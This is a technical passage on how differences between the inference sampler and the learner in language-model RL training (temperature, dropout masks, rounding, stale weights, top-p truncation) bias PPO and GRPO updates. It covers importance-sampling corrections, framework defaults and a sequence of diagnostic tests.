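Their own theorem is narrower than the sign theorem. It covers only successful replies and shows that, when entropy is falling, raising the temperature slightly above 1 slows the fall. A test with importance weights ties the effect to the mismatch. When Wang, Li and colleagues weighted the extra replies to correct for their temperature, entropy declined again, whether the correction was inside or outside the clipped ratio.

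SCOPE-RL uses this drift on purpose to steer entropy toward a target. It adds successful replies, which make up less than 2% of the batch, and samples them at a temperature of up to 1.2 when entropy is below the target and down to 0.8 when it is above. With a target of 0.5 nats, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was 54.84%, compared with 51.60% for GRPO. Targets of 0.25, 0.75 and 1.0 nats gave 53.00%, 53.45% and 53.13%.

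When the extra replies were failures instead of successes, entropy rose from 0.49 nats at step 50 to 7.2 at step 250. The sign theorem probably explains this rise. When entropy is above the target, the controller lowers the temperature, which makes the sampler's distribution sharper than the learner's. Negative advantages then raise entropy further, and the controller keeps the temperature low in response, so entropy keeps rising.

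## How dropout gives the same token different probabilities

Dropout acts inside the network and makes the logits random, so two passes over the same text with the same weights give different probabilities. This differs from temperature and truncation, which act on the logits after the network has computed them.

Dropout comes from supervised learning, where it reduces overfitting. During training, a dropout layer sets each activation (an intermediate value in the network) to zero with probability p and multiplies the others by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the average unchanged. The pattern of zeros is called the dropout mask, m, and each pass normally draws a new one. This mask is unrelated to the set of kept tokens that mask replay stores. Developers usually switch dropout off when running the finished model.

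With dropout on, the network has a different distribution for every mask, π(a | s, m). The average over masks is

π̄(a | s) = Σ_m p(m) · π(a | s, m)

Suppose that the five-token example has only two masks, equally likely, which shift probability between "fine" and "cold":

| Token | Mask 1 | Mask 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| fine | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| cold | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| wet | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
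| odd | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| green | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Suppose also that the network gives exactly the average when dropout is off. In a real network this is only roughly true, because the layers are not linear.

### Learner-only dropout, fresh masks and stored masks

The effect on training depends on which passes use dropout and whether they share a mask.

With learner-only dropout, an inference engine generates replies with dropout off, and the training program scores them with dropout on. The engine's log-probability goes into the denominator of the PPO ratio.

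When dropout is on during both generation and the update, and each pass draws a fresh mask, the system stores a token's log-probability under one mask and the update recomputes it under another.

With stored masks, the system saves the mask along with the token and applies it again in every later pass.

The table shows what happens before any update. The last column compares the learner with a reference model that has identical weights, so the KL penalty should be zero. The reference model runs without dropout in the first row, with its own fresh dropout mask in the second, and with the stored mask in the third.

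| Arrangement | PPO ratio for "fine" | PPO ratio for "cold" | Average log(π/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner-only dropout | 0.80 or 1.20 | 1.40 or 0.60 | −0.032 |
| Fresh masks | 0.67, 1 or 1.50 | 0.43, 1 or 2.33 | +0.063 |
| Stored masks | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When only the learner uses dropout, the probability ratio for "cold" starts outside the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 with either mask. The ratio still averages 1 over the two masks, so a chart of the mean ratio looks normal. The KL estimate is negative, but GRPO's estimator produces a penalty of 0.036 from the same noise.

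Fresh masks spread the ratios further because both the numerator and the denominator are random. The example produces a ratio of exactly 1 only because it has just two possible masks. A real network has so many that two passes almost never use the same one. The KL estimate of 0.063 nats looks like the result of a policy update, although no weight has changed.

Reusing the stored dropout masks removes both errors, so any later change in the ratio comes from the weights. The reference model must also use the stored mask, because if it runs without dropout, the average log-ratio starts at 0.031 instead of zero.

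### Why the average log-probability is too low

The negative KL estimate under learner-only dropout is a case of Jensen's inequality. The logarithm is a concave function, so the average of several logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average:

Σ_m p(m) · log π(a | s, m) ≤ log Σ_m p(m) · π(a | s, m) = log π̄(a | s)

For "cold", the log-probabilities under the two masks are −1.05 and −1.90, which average −1.47. The averaged policy gives the token a probability of 0.25, which has a logarithm of −1.39. For "fine", the average log-probability is −0.714 and the logarithm of the averaged probability is −0.693. The other three tokens have the same probability under both masks, so there is no gap between their two values. Weighted by how often each token occurs, the gaps add up to 0.032, the size of the error in the table.

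To score a reply under several dropout masks, the program has to average the probabilities and then take the logarithm. If it averages the log-probabilities instead, the average converges to the wrong value, and using more masks does not correct it.

When the noise is small, the gap is about half the variance of the log-probability across masks. A standard deviation of 0.1 at each token lowers the average by 0.005 nats, which is negligible for one token but adds up to 5 nats over a reply of 1,000 tokens.

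### What dropout did in untrained networks

Hausknecht and Wagener (2022) carried out the founding study of this problem, *Consistent Dropout for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, on simulated robots and Atari games. They first measured the effect in newly initialised networks with four continuous actions. They ran each network twice on the same state with different dropout masks, took the most likely action from the first run and computed its log-probability in the second.

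| Dropout rate | Plain three-layer network | Four-layer GPT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.83 | −0.83 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −1.14 |
| 0.25 | −0.86 | −1.57 |
| 0.5 | −0.90 | −2.01 |
| 0.75 | −1.13 | −2.47 |
| 0.9 | −6.36 | −2.64 |

A dropout rate of 0.1 barely affected the plain network but lowered the action's probability density in the GPT by about 27%. The density in the plain network fell by a similar amount at a rate of 0.75. Part of the decline occurs because the most likely action under one dropout mask is usually less likely under another. In a plain network with four discrete actions, a rate of 0.1 changed the most likely action in 18% of cases, although its log-probability fell only from −1.31 to −1.35.

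These figures come from small random networks. A trained language model may react more or less strongly, so the figures do not show what a dropout rate of 0.1 would do in RLHF. Hausknecht and Wagener report that the effects grew during training.

### Fresh and stored masks in training

Hausknecht and Wagener then trained agents with PPO and with A2C, a policy gradient method that has neither a ratio nor clipping. The table gives each method's performance at a dropout rate of 0.1 as a fraction of its performance without dropout. The first three tasks use simulated robots and the last three are Atari games.

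| Task | A2C, fresh | A2C, stored | PPO, fresh | PPO, stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Hopper | 0 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| Walker2d | 0 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| Beamrider | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Breakout | 0 | 1.12 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Seaquest | 1.56 | 2.08 | 1.13 | 1.10 |

A2C failed with fresh masks on five of the six tasks. When an action has a very low probability under the new mask, its log-probability approaches minus infinity, and the loss and gradient grow without limit. PPO's clipping limits this growth, so PPO learned more slowly instead of collapsing. On the robot tasks, higher dropout rates did more damage. On HalfCheetah with a dropout rate of 0.5, PPO kept 7% of its performance with fresh masks and 55% with stored ones.

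Fresh masks sometimes did better than stored ones. With PPO on Hopper, they did slightly better at a dropout rate of 0.1, though the reported spreads of 0.31 and 0.20 are much larger than the difference. Stored masks did better on Hopper at 0.25 (1.00 against 0.79) and at 0.5 (1.08 against 0.31). On Breakout at 0.5, fresh masks kept 0.53 and stored masks 0.28. Hausknecht and Wagener found that stored masks could make Atari agents overconfident, with entropy shrinking quickly, and they attribute the occasional benefit of fresh masks to higher entropy. The Seaquest figures are weak evidence because every method played that game poorly.

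The two PPO arms also differed in early stopping, which ends updates on a batch once the estimated KL between the old and new policies passes a threshold. With fresh masks, the noise alone often exceeded the threshold immediately and prevented any learning. The 0.063 nats in the example would exceed a threshold of 0.01. Hausknecht and Wagener therefore turned early stopping off for fresh masks and left it on for stored ones. On Atari, they found that PPO without dropout also did worse with early stopping off, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the masks. Each condition had three runs.

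They also added dropout to three existing reinforcement learning libraries and trained on HalfCheetah. In Tianshou, all 16 PPO runs with dropout ended early with invalid numbers. In Stable-Baselines3, every run finished, and dropout lowered PPO's final score by 21% on average. Scores fell in networks with tanh activations, which stay between −1 and 1. But with ReLU activations, which have no upper limit, runs at dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.25 scored between 1,825 and 2,463, compared with 1,232 and 1,277 for the runs without dropout. Each setting had only one run, so both patterns are uncertain, but the harm from dropout clearly depends on the surrounding code.

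### The GPT experiments

The experiment closest to RLHF replaced the plain network with a GPT trained with PPO on HalfCheetah. The GPT had four layers, four attention heads, a hidden size of 64 and a context of up to eight steps. It learned at every dropout rate tested when the masks were stored, but did no better than random actions at any rate when fresh masks were used.

This is strong evidence that stored masks work in a transformer, but the failure with fresh masks is harder to interpret. The published settings list the same KL threshold of 0.01 for both versions of the GPT. If early stopping was active with fresh masks, the model may have failed because it received almost no updates, and the experiment would then provide little evidence about the quality of the gradient. The model is also tiny, outputs continuous movements and starts from random weights, whereas RLHF starts from a trained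 language model.

### Two correct gradients

Hausknecht and Wagener derive two ways to compute the policy gradient correctly when the sampler uses dropout.

The marginalised gradient treats the averaged policy π̄ as the learner. Differentiating its logarithm gives

∇ log π̄(a) = Σ_m p(m) ∇π(a | m) / Σ_m p(m) π(a | m)

Since ∇π(a | m) = π(a | m) · ∇ log π(a | m), this becomes

∇ log π̄(a) = Σ_m p(m | a) · ∇ log π(a | m), with p(m | a) = p(m) π(a | m) / π̄(a)

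The correct weight for each mask is its probability given the token that the sampler drew. If the token is "cold", the weights are 0.35/0.50 = 0.7 for mask 1 and 0.3 for mask 2. Scoring with a fresh mask gives both a weight of 0.5, which causes the error.

A network has far too many masks to list, so the training program draws N of them, weights each by π(a | m) and rescales the weights to sum to one. This needs no stored masks, but it takes N passes per token. In a PPO test on HalfCheetah, the estimate was so noisy that learning was highly unstable even with 100 masks. The paper's formula may have contributed, because it multiplies each weight by p(m) even though the masks are already drawn from p(m), so that factor counts twice. At a dropout rate of 0.5, all masks are equally likely and the extra factor cancels. At 0.1, each additional zero in a mask divides its weight by nine, so a handful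 of masks with few zeros would dominate.

The conditioned gradient treats the mask as part of the action. The sampler draws a pair (a, m) with probability

π(a, m | s) = p(m) · π(a | s, m)

Only the token affects the reward, and p(m) does not depend on the weights. The score of the pair is therefore

∇ log π(a, m | s) = ∇ log p(m) + ∇ log π(a | s, m) = ∇ log π(a | s, m)

The training program only has to score each token under the dropout mask that produced it. The probability of drawing that mask, p(m), also cancels from the PPO ratio. Training is then on-policy for each mask, so a constant advantage causes no drift.

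Hausknecht and Wagener call this method consistent dropout. The stored mask is a draw from p(m | a), so a single mask gives an unbiased sample of the marginalised gradient, with no weights to estimate.

Training with stored masks improves the policy as it behaves with dropout on. In tests on HalfCheetah, switching dropout off after training raised the scores of agents trained with stored masks by an average of 2% at a dropout rate of 0.1, 17% at 0.25 and 46% at 0.5. Agents trained with fresh masks scored about the same with dropout on or off.

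### Why stored masks do not fit a separate inference engine

In small networks, the masks often take less space than the states or actions, but language models need larger masks. The 774-million-parameter GPT-2 has 36 layers, each with two dropout layers that act on vectors of 1,280 numbers. At one bit per number, these masks take about 11.5 kilobytes per token. Dropout on the attention weights requires additional space that grows with the length of the text.

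The larger obstacle to consistent dropout is that modern systems usually generate replies in an engine such as vLLM or SGLang, which runs without dropout, so there is no random mask to store. The learner can then reproduce the sampler's distribution only with dropout turned off, which makes consistent dropout the same as no dropout.

The training program could instead draw a mask in its first scoring pass and reuse it for the whole batch. The PPO ratio would start at exactly 1, but this is pipeline B again: the ratio compares the masked learner with itself, while the tokens come from the network without dropout. By the same derivation as for temperature, a constant advantage c then produces the expected update

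−c · ∇ Σ_m p(m) · KL( μ ‖ π(· | m) )

A positive constant therefore makes the model less sensitive to dropout, and a negative one makes it more sensitive. Neither mask in the example makes the sampler sharper or flatter than the learner, as Wang and colleagues define those terms, so their sign theorem does not predict how entropy changes.

Importance weights can correct this mismatch because every token keeps a nonzero probability under dropout. In the example, the average squared weight is 1.06 under either mask, compared with 1.70 for sampling at T = 0.5. Switching dropout off avoids this extra noise.

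### Dropout settings in RLHF code

OpenAI's choice in 2019 to train the policy without dropout became a convention. Hugging Face followed it in a 2024 reproduction of OpenAI's work on summarising Reddit posts, with models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. According to the paper, dropout makes the log-probabilities of the same tokens impossible to reproduce, so the KL penalty is unreliable and PPO's ratios are not 1 in the first round of training on a batch. For consistency, Hugging Face also turned dropout off when training the reward model and when fine-tuning on human summaries. The paper presents the setting as an implementation detail and reports no run with dropout on for comparison.

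The TRL library lets the user turn off dropout in GRPO training with the `disable_dropout` option. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists the option as off by default but recommends it for training with a reference model, because it prevents the model from producing different log-probabilities for the same input. The default is harmless for models whose dropout rates are zero, as in the standard configurations of Llama and Qwen models. GPT-2's standard configuration sets the rates to 0.1, so dropout stays active unless the user turns the option on.

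If a model has active dropout, the effect the user sees depends on how TRL obtains the old log-probabilities. Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py*, the trainer's source code, shows two ways to do this. When the model's own code generates the replies and each batch is used for only one update, TRL copies the new log-probabilities and uses the copy as the old ones. The ratio of new to old probabilities is then always exactly 1, so dropout cannot affect its value.

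When TRL uses vLLM with the default correction, it computes the old log-probabilities in a separate pass. It turns off gradients for that pass, but this does not turn off dropout, so a model in training mode draws one mask there and another in the update. The different masks add noise to the PPO ratio. TRL also computes an importance weight from the difference between the old log-probabilities and those vLLM reported, and dropout adds error to this weight because it is applied in TRL's pass but not in vLLM's.

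By default, TRL adds these differences over the whole reply and discards replies whose weight exceeds 3. Suppose dropout gives each log-probability a standard deviation of 0.1, and the noise is independent across 1,000 tokens. The sum then averages −5, and a typical reply has a weight of e⁻⁵, or 0.007. Without this cutoff, the weights would still average 1, but only because of rare replies with very large weights. TRL discards those replies, so if the sum follows a normal distribution, the average weight that remains is about 0.11. The model would learn at roughly a ninth of the intended rate, from a small and arbitrary selection of replies.

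### Dropout in LoRA adapters

A model without dropout can acquire it through LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights W and trains two small matrices A and B beside them. The output of a layer with input x becomes

W x + (α / r) · B A · dropout(x)

where r is the size of the small matrices and α a scaling constant. Dropout here affects only the adapter. Its noise is proportional to the adapter's own contribution: if output i of the adapter is a sum of terms c_ij, one for each input j, dropout at rate p gives it a standard deviation of

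√( p / (1 − p) ) · √( Σ_j c_ij² )

The first factor is 0.23 at a rate of 0.05 and 0.33 at 0.1.

LoRA normally initializes its B matrix to zero, so the adapter contributes nothing at first and its dropout has no effect. A test of the PPO ratio or the KL before the first update therefore passes, and the noise appears only as the adapter learns. With a new adapter, TRL computes the reference model's log-probabilities with the adapter disabled, which also removes its dropout. Only the learner's log-probabilities are then noisy, so the plain log-ratio is biased downward, and this bias grows during training.

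TRL adds the LoRA adapter before it applies `disable_dropout`, so the option also covers LoRA dropout. According to verl's *RL(HF) algorithms with LoRA Support*, the LoRA dropout rate defaults to zero for models trained with Megatron. Whether verl merges the adapter into the model's weights before sending them to vLLM or has vLLM load it separately, vLLM generates without dropout, so if a user raises the rate, dropout applies only in the learner.

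It is unclear how much this harms training in practice. None of the works named here is a controlled comparison of LoRA dropout rates under PPO or GRPO at scale, and Hausknecht and Wagener trained whole networks without adapters. Low rates may do little harm while the adapter is small. Setting the rate to zero removes the mismatch without extra computation, but it also removes any protection against overfitting that dropout might have provided, which these experiments did not measure for language models.

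## Numerical differences, outdated samplers and how to check a training system

A system's sampler can differ from its learner even if the system samples at temperature 1 without truncation and turns dropout off. The inference engine and the training program are separate programs that round numbers differently, and in many systems the engine also runs on older weights.

### Why two programs disagree about the same weights

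Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language model training, keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 changes nothing. Adding the two 1s together first and then adding 256 gives 258. GPU programs usually add in a more precise format and round afterwards, which makes the errors smaller but doesn't remove them.

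Engines and training programs split the same sums in different ways because they are optimised for different workloads. The order of addition can also change within one engine. The lecture slides *LLM Training Rollout Mismatch* list the batch size, the number of GPUs that share the model and the type of GPU as causes. Identical requests to the same engine can therefore produce slightly different probabilities, depending on what else the engine is processing.

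Some systems accept a wider gap to save time and memory, running the engine in an 8-bit format (FP8) while the learner stays in BF16. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) reports that this combination causes larger discrepancies in larger mixture-of-experts models. Using FP8 for both sampling and training effectively removed the part of the discrepancy that came from quantisation.

A mixture-of-experts model has many small networks, called experts, in each layer, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Because the router either selects an expert or leaves it out, a rounding error can swap one expert for another with almost the same router score, which changes the input to every later layer.

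### How large the differences are

*Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared vLLM with Hugging Face's Transformers library, using identical weights and BF16 in both. It measured one ordinary (dense) model with 14 billion parameters and one mixture-of-experts model, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B. The first three rows below cover the 256 most probable tokens at 6,000 positions. The last three cover about 12 million sampled tokens per model and use log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)).

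| Difference between the two programs | Dense | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, standard deviation | 0.079 | 0.336 |
| Log-probability, share above 0.5 | 0.003% | 9.87% |
| Log-probability, largest | 1.00 | 10.47 |
| Log-odds, 99th percentile | 0.34 | 1.06 |
| Log-odds, 99.9th percentile | 0.69 | 2.04 |
| Log-odds, largest | 2.13 | 19.38 |

In the mixture-of-experts model, about one token in 1,000 has a log-odds difference above 2.04. Such a difference turns a probability of 0.50 into 0.11 or 0.89.

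Yu and colleagues also recorded which experts each program chose. The two programs chose different experts in 3.7 of the 24 layers on average, and the same experts in every layer at only 8% of positions. The standard deviation of the log-probability differences was 0.240 where all layers matched and 0.457 where at least seven differed. Even the lower figure is three times that of the dense model. Mismatches at earlier tokens may explain part of this remaining difference, because their effects carry over to later tokens. The comparison covers only one model of each kind, so it does not show how large the gap would be for other mixture-of-experts models.

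These differences can also change during training. According to *Beyond Precision* (2026), their size depends on the model's current weights, and smaller updates suppress them. A measurement taken before the first training step may therefore understate the mismatch later.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) believe that a growing mismatch between the engine and the learner can make training collapse. At ByteDance, they trained Qwen3-14B-Base to solve problems with tools, and four GRPO runs learned stably for a period, then collapsed as their gradients suddenly exploded. Some of the runs took a single update per batch, so they were nominally on-policy. The team came to suspect the mismatch because the usual fixes did not help, which is an argument by elimination. They have since revised their post to limit its claims to the runs that support them.

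### Samplers that lag behind the learner

Generation and training can run at the same time on separate GPUs if the engine is allowed to use older weights. Yang, Shi and colleagues, whose *Stale but Stable* trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model this way, split the mismatch at each token into two parts:

log( π / μ ) = log( π / π_sync ) + log( π_sync / μ )

π_sync is the learner at the time the engine last received its weights. The first part comes from the updates since then, and the second from the differences between the two programs. Suppose the engine gives "cold" a probability of 0.22, the training program gives it 0.25 with the same weights, and later updates have raised the training program's probability to 0.28. The total log-ratio is 0.24, of which 0.11 comes from the updates and 0.13 from the differences between the programs.

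Yang, Shi and colleagues compared a lag of 1, where the engine receives new weights after every training step, with a lag of 8. Accuracy on their evaluation benchmark stayed near 0.30 at lag 1, but at lag 8 it peaked near 0.34 and then fell to about 0.14 by step 449. The average size of the log-ratio spiked above 0.03 at lag 8. This average is small, but a long tail of tokens had far larger ratios.

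Some systems update the engine's weights while it is still generating a reply. Different tokens of one reply then come from different versions of the model, so no single checkpoint can reproduce all their probabilities. The log-probability that the engine records as it samples each token is still correct.

An outdated sampler also causes drift, but unlike truncation, it has no fixed effect on entropy. In a small simulation without importance weights, Wang and colleagues found that a positive average advantage pulled the learner back toward the older policy in at least 99.5% of steps, and a negative one pushed it further away. A pull toward the older policy partly undoes the latest change, so it raises entropy if entropy has been falling and lowers it if entropy has been rising.

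### Truncated importance sampling

In August 2025, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed correcting for the engine with a capped importance weight in front of the PPO objective:

min( π_old / μ, C ) · min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ), with r = π / π_old

This is the decoupled objective of Hilton and colleagues with a cap on the outer weight. μ is the probability the engine recorded when it drew the token. π_old is the probability the training program computes for the same token before the first update on the batch. π is the learner's current probability and the only one of the three that carries a gradient.

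For "cold", the first factor is 0.25/0.22 = 1.14 and r is 0.28/0.25 = 1.12, which is inside the clipping range. A system that put μ in the denominator of a single ratio would get 1.27 and clip the token.

verl implements the same three-policy structure under the names rollout, proximal and current policy. If the engine's weights are several updates old and the training program computes π_old with newer ones, the first factor has to correct for the age of the weights as well as for the software.

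Yao and colleagues tested the method on a dense 32-billion-parameter model. A later version, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, reports that the method improves ordinary BF16 training and keeps training stable even when the engine uses aggressive quantisation.

Yang, Shi and colleagues tested the cap with outdated weights, both on its own and together with routing replay. Routing replay stores the engine's choice of experts and makes the learner use the same ones. They also compared GRPO with GSPO, which replaces each reply's token ratios with a single ratio, their geometric mean. The table gives each run's best accuracy on the 2024 AIME.

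| Method | Lag 1 | Lag 8 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.25% | 30.17%, collapsed later |
| GRPO, capped weights | 31.62% | 31.46% |
| GRPO, routing replay | 31.83% | 29.58% |
| GSPO | 32.25% | 31.46%, collapsed later |
| GSPO, capped weights | 32.88% | 31.21% |
| GSPO, routing replay | 34.00% | 33.13% |
| GSPO, both | 31.88% | 32.92% |

The AIME has 30 problems a year, so one percentage point is less than a third of a problem, and most of these differences mean little. The clearer result is that neither run with capped weights at lag 8 collapsed in the logged period, while both uncorrected runs did. Routing replay appears to help GSPO, though it did not help GRPO at lag 8.

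Weights for whole replies would also correct the distribution of prefixes, but they are far noisier. Li and Liu (2025) show that the variance of these weights can grow as (1 + χ²)^T, where χ² measures the mismatch at one token and T is the number of tokens in the reply. If χ² is 0.001, this factor is 2.7 for a reply of 1,000 tokens and about 22,000 for one of 10,000.

### Calibrated importance sampling

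A fixed cap treats a weight of 2.5 in the same way at every token, although the same disagreement between the programs produces different weights for common and rare tokens. Yu and colleagues separate the two effects. Let p be the training program's probability for the sampled token, π_old(a), and q the engine's, μ(a). The difference in log-odds is

d = log( p / (1 − p) ) − log( q / (1 − q) )

Taking the exponential and multiplying by 1 − p gives p(1 − q)/q, which equals p/q − p. The importance weight is therefore

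p / q = p + (1 − p) · exp(d)

When p is close to 1, even a large disagreement barely changes the weight, because of the factor 1 − p. In the measurements on the mixture-of-experts model, the typical size of d varied by a factor of only 1.8 between the most and least certain tokens, while the typical size of log(p/q) varied by a factor of about 320,000. Yu and colleagues conclude that one threshold on d can identify unusual disagreements however certain the model is of a token.

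Their method, calibrated importance sampling, limits exp(d) to 1 + λ. In terms of the weight, this is

weight = min( p / q, 1 + λ · (1 − p) )

with λ at 2.3. In practice they replace 1 − p with 0.005 wherever it is smaller, because the cap would otherwise act on the rounding of the stored log-probabilities.

| Learner p | Engine q | Log-odds difference | Exact weight | Capped at 2 | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
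| 0.99 | 0.90 | 2.40 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.39 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 2.15 |
| 0.03 | 0.012 | 0.93 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 |

The fixed cap reduces the weight in the last row, where the programs' outputs differ least, but not in the first row, where they differ most. The calibrated cap reduces the weight in the first row and leaves the last row unchanged.

The weights have no lower limit because weights below 1 cannot explode. In a mixture-of-experts model after 86 training steps, weights above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance. When Yu and colleagues also raised very small weights, average accuracy fell from 34.78% to 6.01%. Removing the 0.005 floor reduced average accuracy to 29.02%.

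The experiments used three mixture-of-experts models trained on GSM8K, with three seeds per method, and measured average accuracy with greedy decoding over five mathematics benchmarks. IcePop, one of the methods compared, discards tokens whose weight lies outside a fixed interval.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.93 | 35.21 | 67.84 |
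| No correction | 30.99 | 35.83 | 68.26 |
| Exact weights | 32.48 | 35.47 | 68.72 |
| Capped at 2 | 31.40 | 36.02 | 69.14 |
| IcePop | 34.18 | 36.73 | 68.99 |
| FP16 in both programs | 31.02 | 36.07 | 68.53 |
| Calibrated | 34.78 | 37.16 | 69.88 |

Calibrated weights have the highest average on all three models, but their lead over the next-best method is 0.4 to 0.7 points, about as large as the variation between seeds. On the first model, the lead also depends on λ, because every other positive value tested scored between 32.53 and 34.08, below IcePop. The gain over no correction is better supported, at 3.8 points on the first model and 1.3 and 1.6 on the others. FP16 keeps eleven significant binary digits instead of eight, but here it barely improved on the uncorrected runs.

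### Why these weights miss truncation

Rounding, quantisation, expert routing and outdated weights change each token's probability but never reduce it to zero, so the support condition holds and importance weights can correct for the change.

Top-k and top-p filtering break this condition, and the calibrated cap helps no more than a fixed one, because both caps act only on weights above 1 and truncation alone gives weights below 1. While the filters stay on, removing the drift requires a correction on the learner's side, such as mask replay or score centering.

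Raw log-probabilities make the problem harder to see. The denominator then comes from the engine's distribution before filtering, so the weight reflects rounding differences but not the filter. Yu and colleagues specify the raw value recorded at sampling for their method. This equals the processed value under exact sampling, but a team that later turns on top-p and leaves vLLM in its default mode would keep correcting for rounding without noticing the larger mismatch from the filter.

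### What training frameworks and published recipes do

Wang and colleagues read the source code of 19 trainers for their October 2026 survey. Twelve of them sample by default at temperature 1 with top-p and top-k off. A thirteenth, open-instruct, also sets temperature and top-p to 1, but the survey gives no value for top-k. In Megatron-LM and torchforge, top-k depends on the model's file or the engine, and two other frameworks leave the settings to the user or the task.

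Only ROLL truncated by default. It sampled at T = 0.95 with top-p 0.7 and top-k 50, and its learner did not divide the logits by the temperature or correct for the filters. In the five-token example, these settings keep only "fine" and "cold", with probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33, and exclude tokens that hold 25% of the learner's probability.

The trainers differ more in what happens once a user turns a filter on:

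| Response to truncation | Trainers |
|---|---|
| Replays the mask automatically | TRL's AsyncGRPOTrainer, prime-rl, slime (top-p only) |
| Recomputes the kept set automatically | NeMo-RL |
| Offers a correction, off by default | verl (score centering), SkyRL (mask replay), Unsloth (recomputed set) |
| Refuses to truncate | torchtitan |
| No correction | OpenRLHF, TRL's GRPOTrainer, open-instruct, Megatron-LM, ROLL, AReaL, torchforge, tinker-cookbook, ART, Atropos, rLLM |

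The same library can appear in two rows. TRL's contributors merged the correction for the asynchronous trainer on 16 October 2026, but the ordinary GRPO trainer had none in the version that Wang and colleagues read. Several other frameworks also added corrections only in 2026. Older releases could be worse than the table shows, because recipes from TRL 0.16 and 0.17, EasyR1 0.3 and Unsloth's GRPO notebooks truncated with top-k 50, top-p 0.99 or min-p 0.1. The survey describes one commit of each project, so users have to check the version they have installed.

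PyTorch's torchtitan has the strictest rule. On 4 October 2026 its contributors merged a change that rejects any top-p below 1 until the trainer can replay truncated sampling. The default temperature is 0.8, and since October the learner has divided the logits by it. According to an earlier automated review of a torchtitan pull request, truncation makes the policy sharper or flatter, and the effect does not average out over a group. Users lose the filter, but they get a visible error instead of a silent one. Such a check can only act on settings available to the trainer, so it would not catch a filter that an inference server adds by itself.

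Wang and colleagues also collected 123 technical reports, papers and recipes. They excluded 18 that they had gathered specifically because the underlying framework truncated by default. The other 105 divide as follows:

| Training sampler | Entries |
|---|---|
| No truncation, matched temperature | 46 |
| Truncation with a correction | 2 |
| Truncation without a correction | 5 |
| Temperature that the learner does not apply | 2 |
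| Not disclosed | 50 |

Seven of the 55 reports that disclosed their sampler, or 13%, trained with an uncorrected mismatch. Most reports on large models are among the 50 that did not disclose it, so the figure describes public recipes and is weak evidence about the largest training runs. The share among all 105 could be anywhere from 7%, if none of those 50 had an uncorrected mismatch, to 54%, if all of them did.

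### Five tests, in order

The order matters because each test relies on the earlier ones to rule out simpler explanations.

1. Log the effective sampling settings.
2. Compare the engine's processed log-probabilities with the learner's on identical weights.
3. Check that the first PPO ratio is 1 and the initial KL to an identical reference is 0.
4. Score the same text twice.
5. Log the kept mass.

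**The effective settings** are those the engine applies after merging the request with its own defaults and the model's configuration file. The log should include temperature, top-k, top-p, min-p, penalties, minimum length, banned tokens, the log-probability mode and the version of the weights. This exposes any inherited top-k, temperature that the learner does not use or outdated sampler. The log does not show effects outside the settings, such as dropout and rounding, and it can be wrong if the engine ignores or reorders an option. A direct check for top-k is to draw 10,000 single tokens after a prompt with many plausible continuations. If the draws include no more than 20 different tokens, a top-k of 20 is probably active.

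**The comparison on identical weights** needs a pause in training, so that engine and learner hold the same checkpoint. The engine generates replies with the usual settings, and the training program scores them exactly as it does in training. vLLM computes processed log-probabilities from the same filtered logits that it samples from, so they describe μ. The stored values should have 32 bits, because BF16 numbers between 1 and 2 are 0.008 apart, almost as much as the effect of excluding 1% of the probability. In the five-token example, each fault leaves a different trace in the weights π/μ:

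| Fault | Mean weight | Effective sample size | log π − log μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 for every token |
| T = 0.5, learner at 1 | 1 | 0.59 | −0.38 for "fine", +2.43 for "green" |
| Top-p 0.85 | 0.90 | 1 | −0.11 for every token |
| ROLL's defaults, learner at 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | −0.30 for "fine", −0.26 for "cold" |
| Dropout in the learner only | 1 | 0.94 | changes with each pass |
| Top-p 0.85, raw log-probabilities | 1 | 1 | 0 for every token |

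The mean weight detects truncation and the effective sample size detects temperature, but neither detects both. The test requires processed values because the last row is identical to the first. The test also misses outdated model weights, because it removes them by design, and it can miss mild truncation in a mixture-of-experts model. In the trained model that Yu and colleagues measured, the importance weights varied so much that their mean over 500,000 tokens would have a standard error of about 0.007, even if the tokens were independent. With an average kept mass of 0.99, the shift to detect would be only 0.01.

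**The first ratio and the initial KL** should be checked at every token, since averages can hide errors that cancel. A ratio other than 1 before the first update points to dropout with fresh masks, a temperature applied in only one scoring pass, or a misalignment between tokens and their log-probabilities. If the denominator uses the engine's value, it can also point to a sampler mismatch. A nonzero KL to a reference with identical weights shows that the training program treats the two models differently. If the training program computes both probabilities in the ratio, neither check involves μ, so both can pass under any temperature or filter. The ratio check can't detect any errors when the trainer uses the new log-probabilities as the old ones, as TRL does in some configurations.

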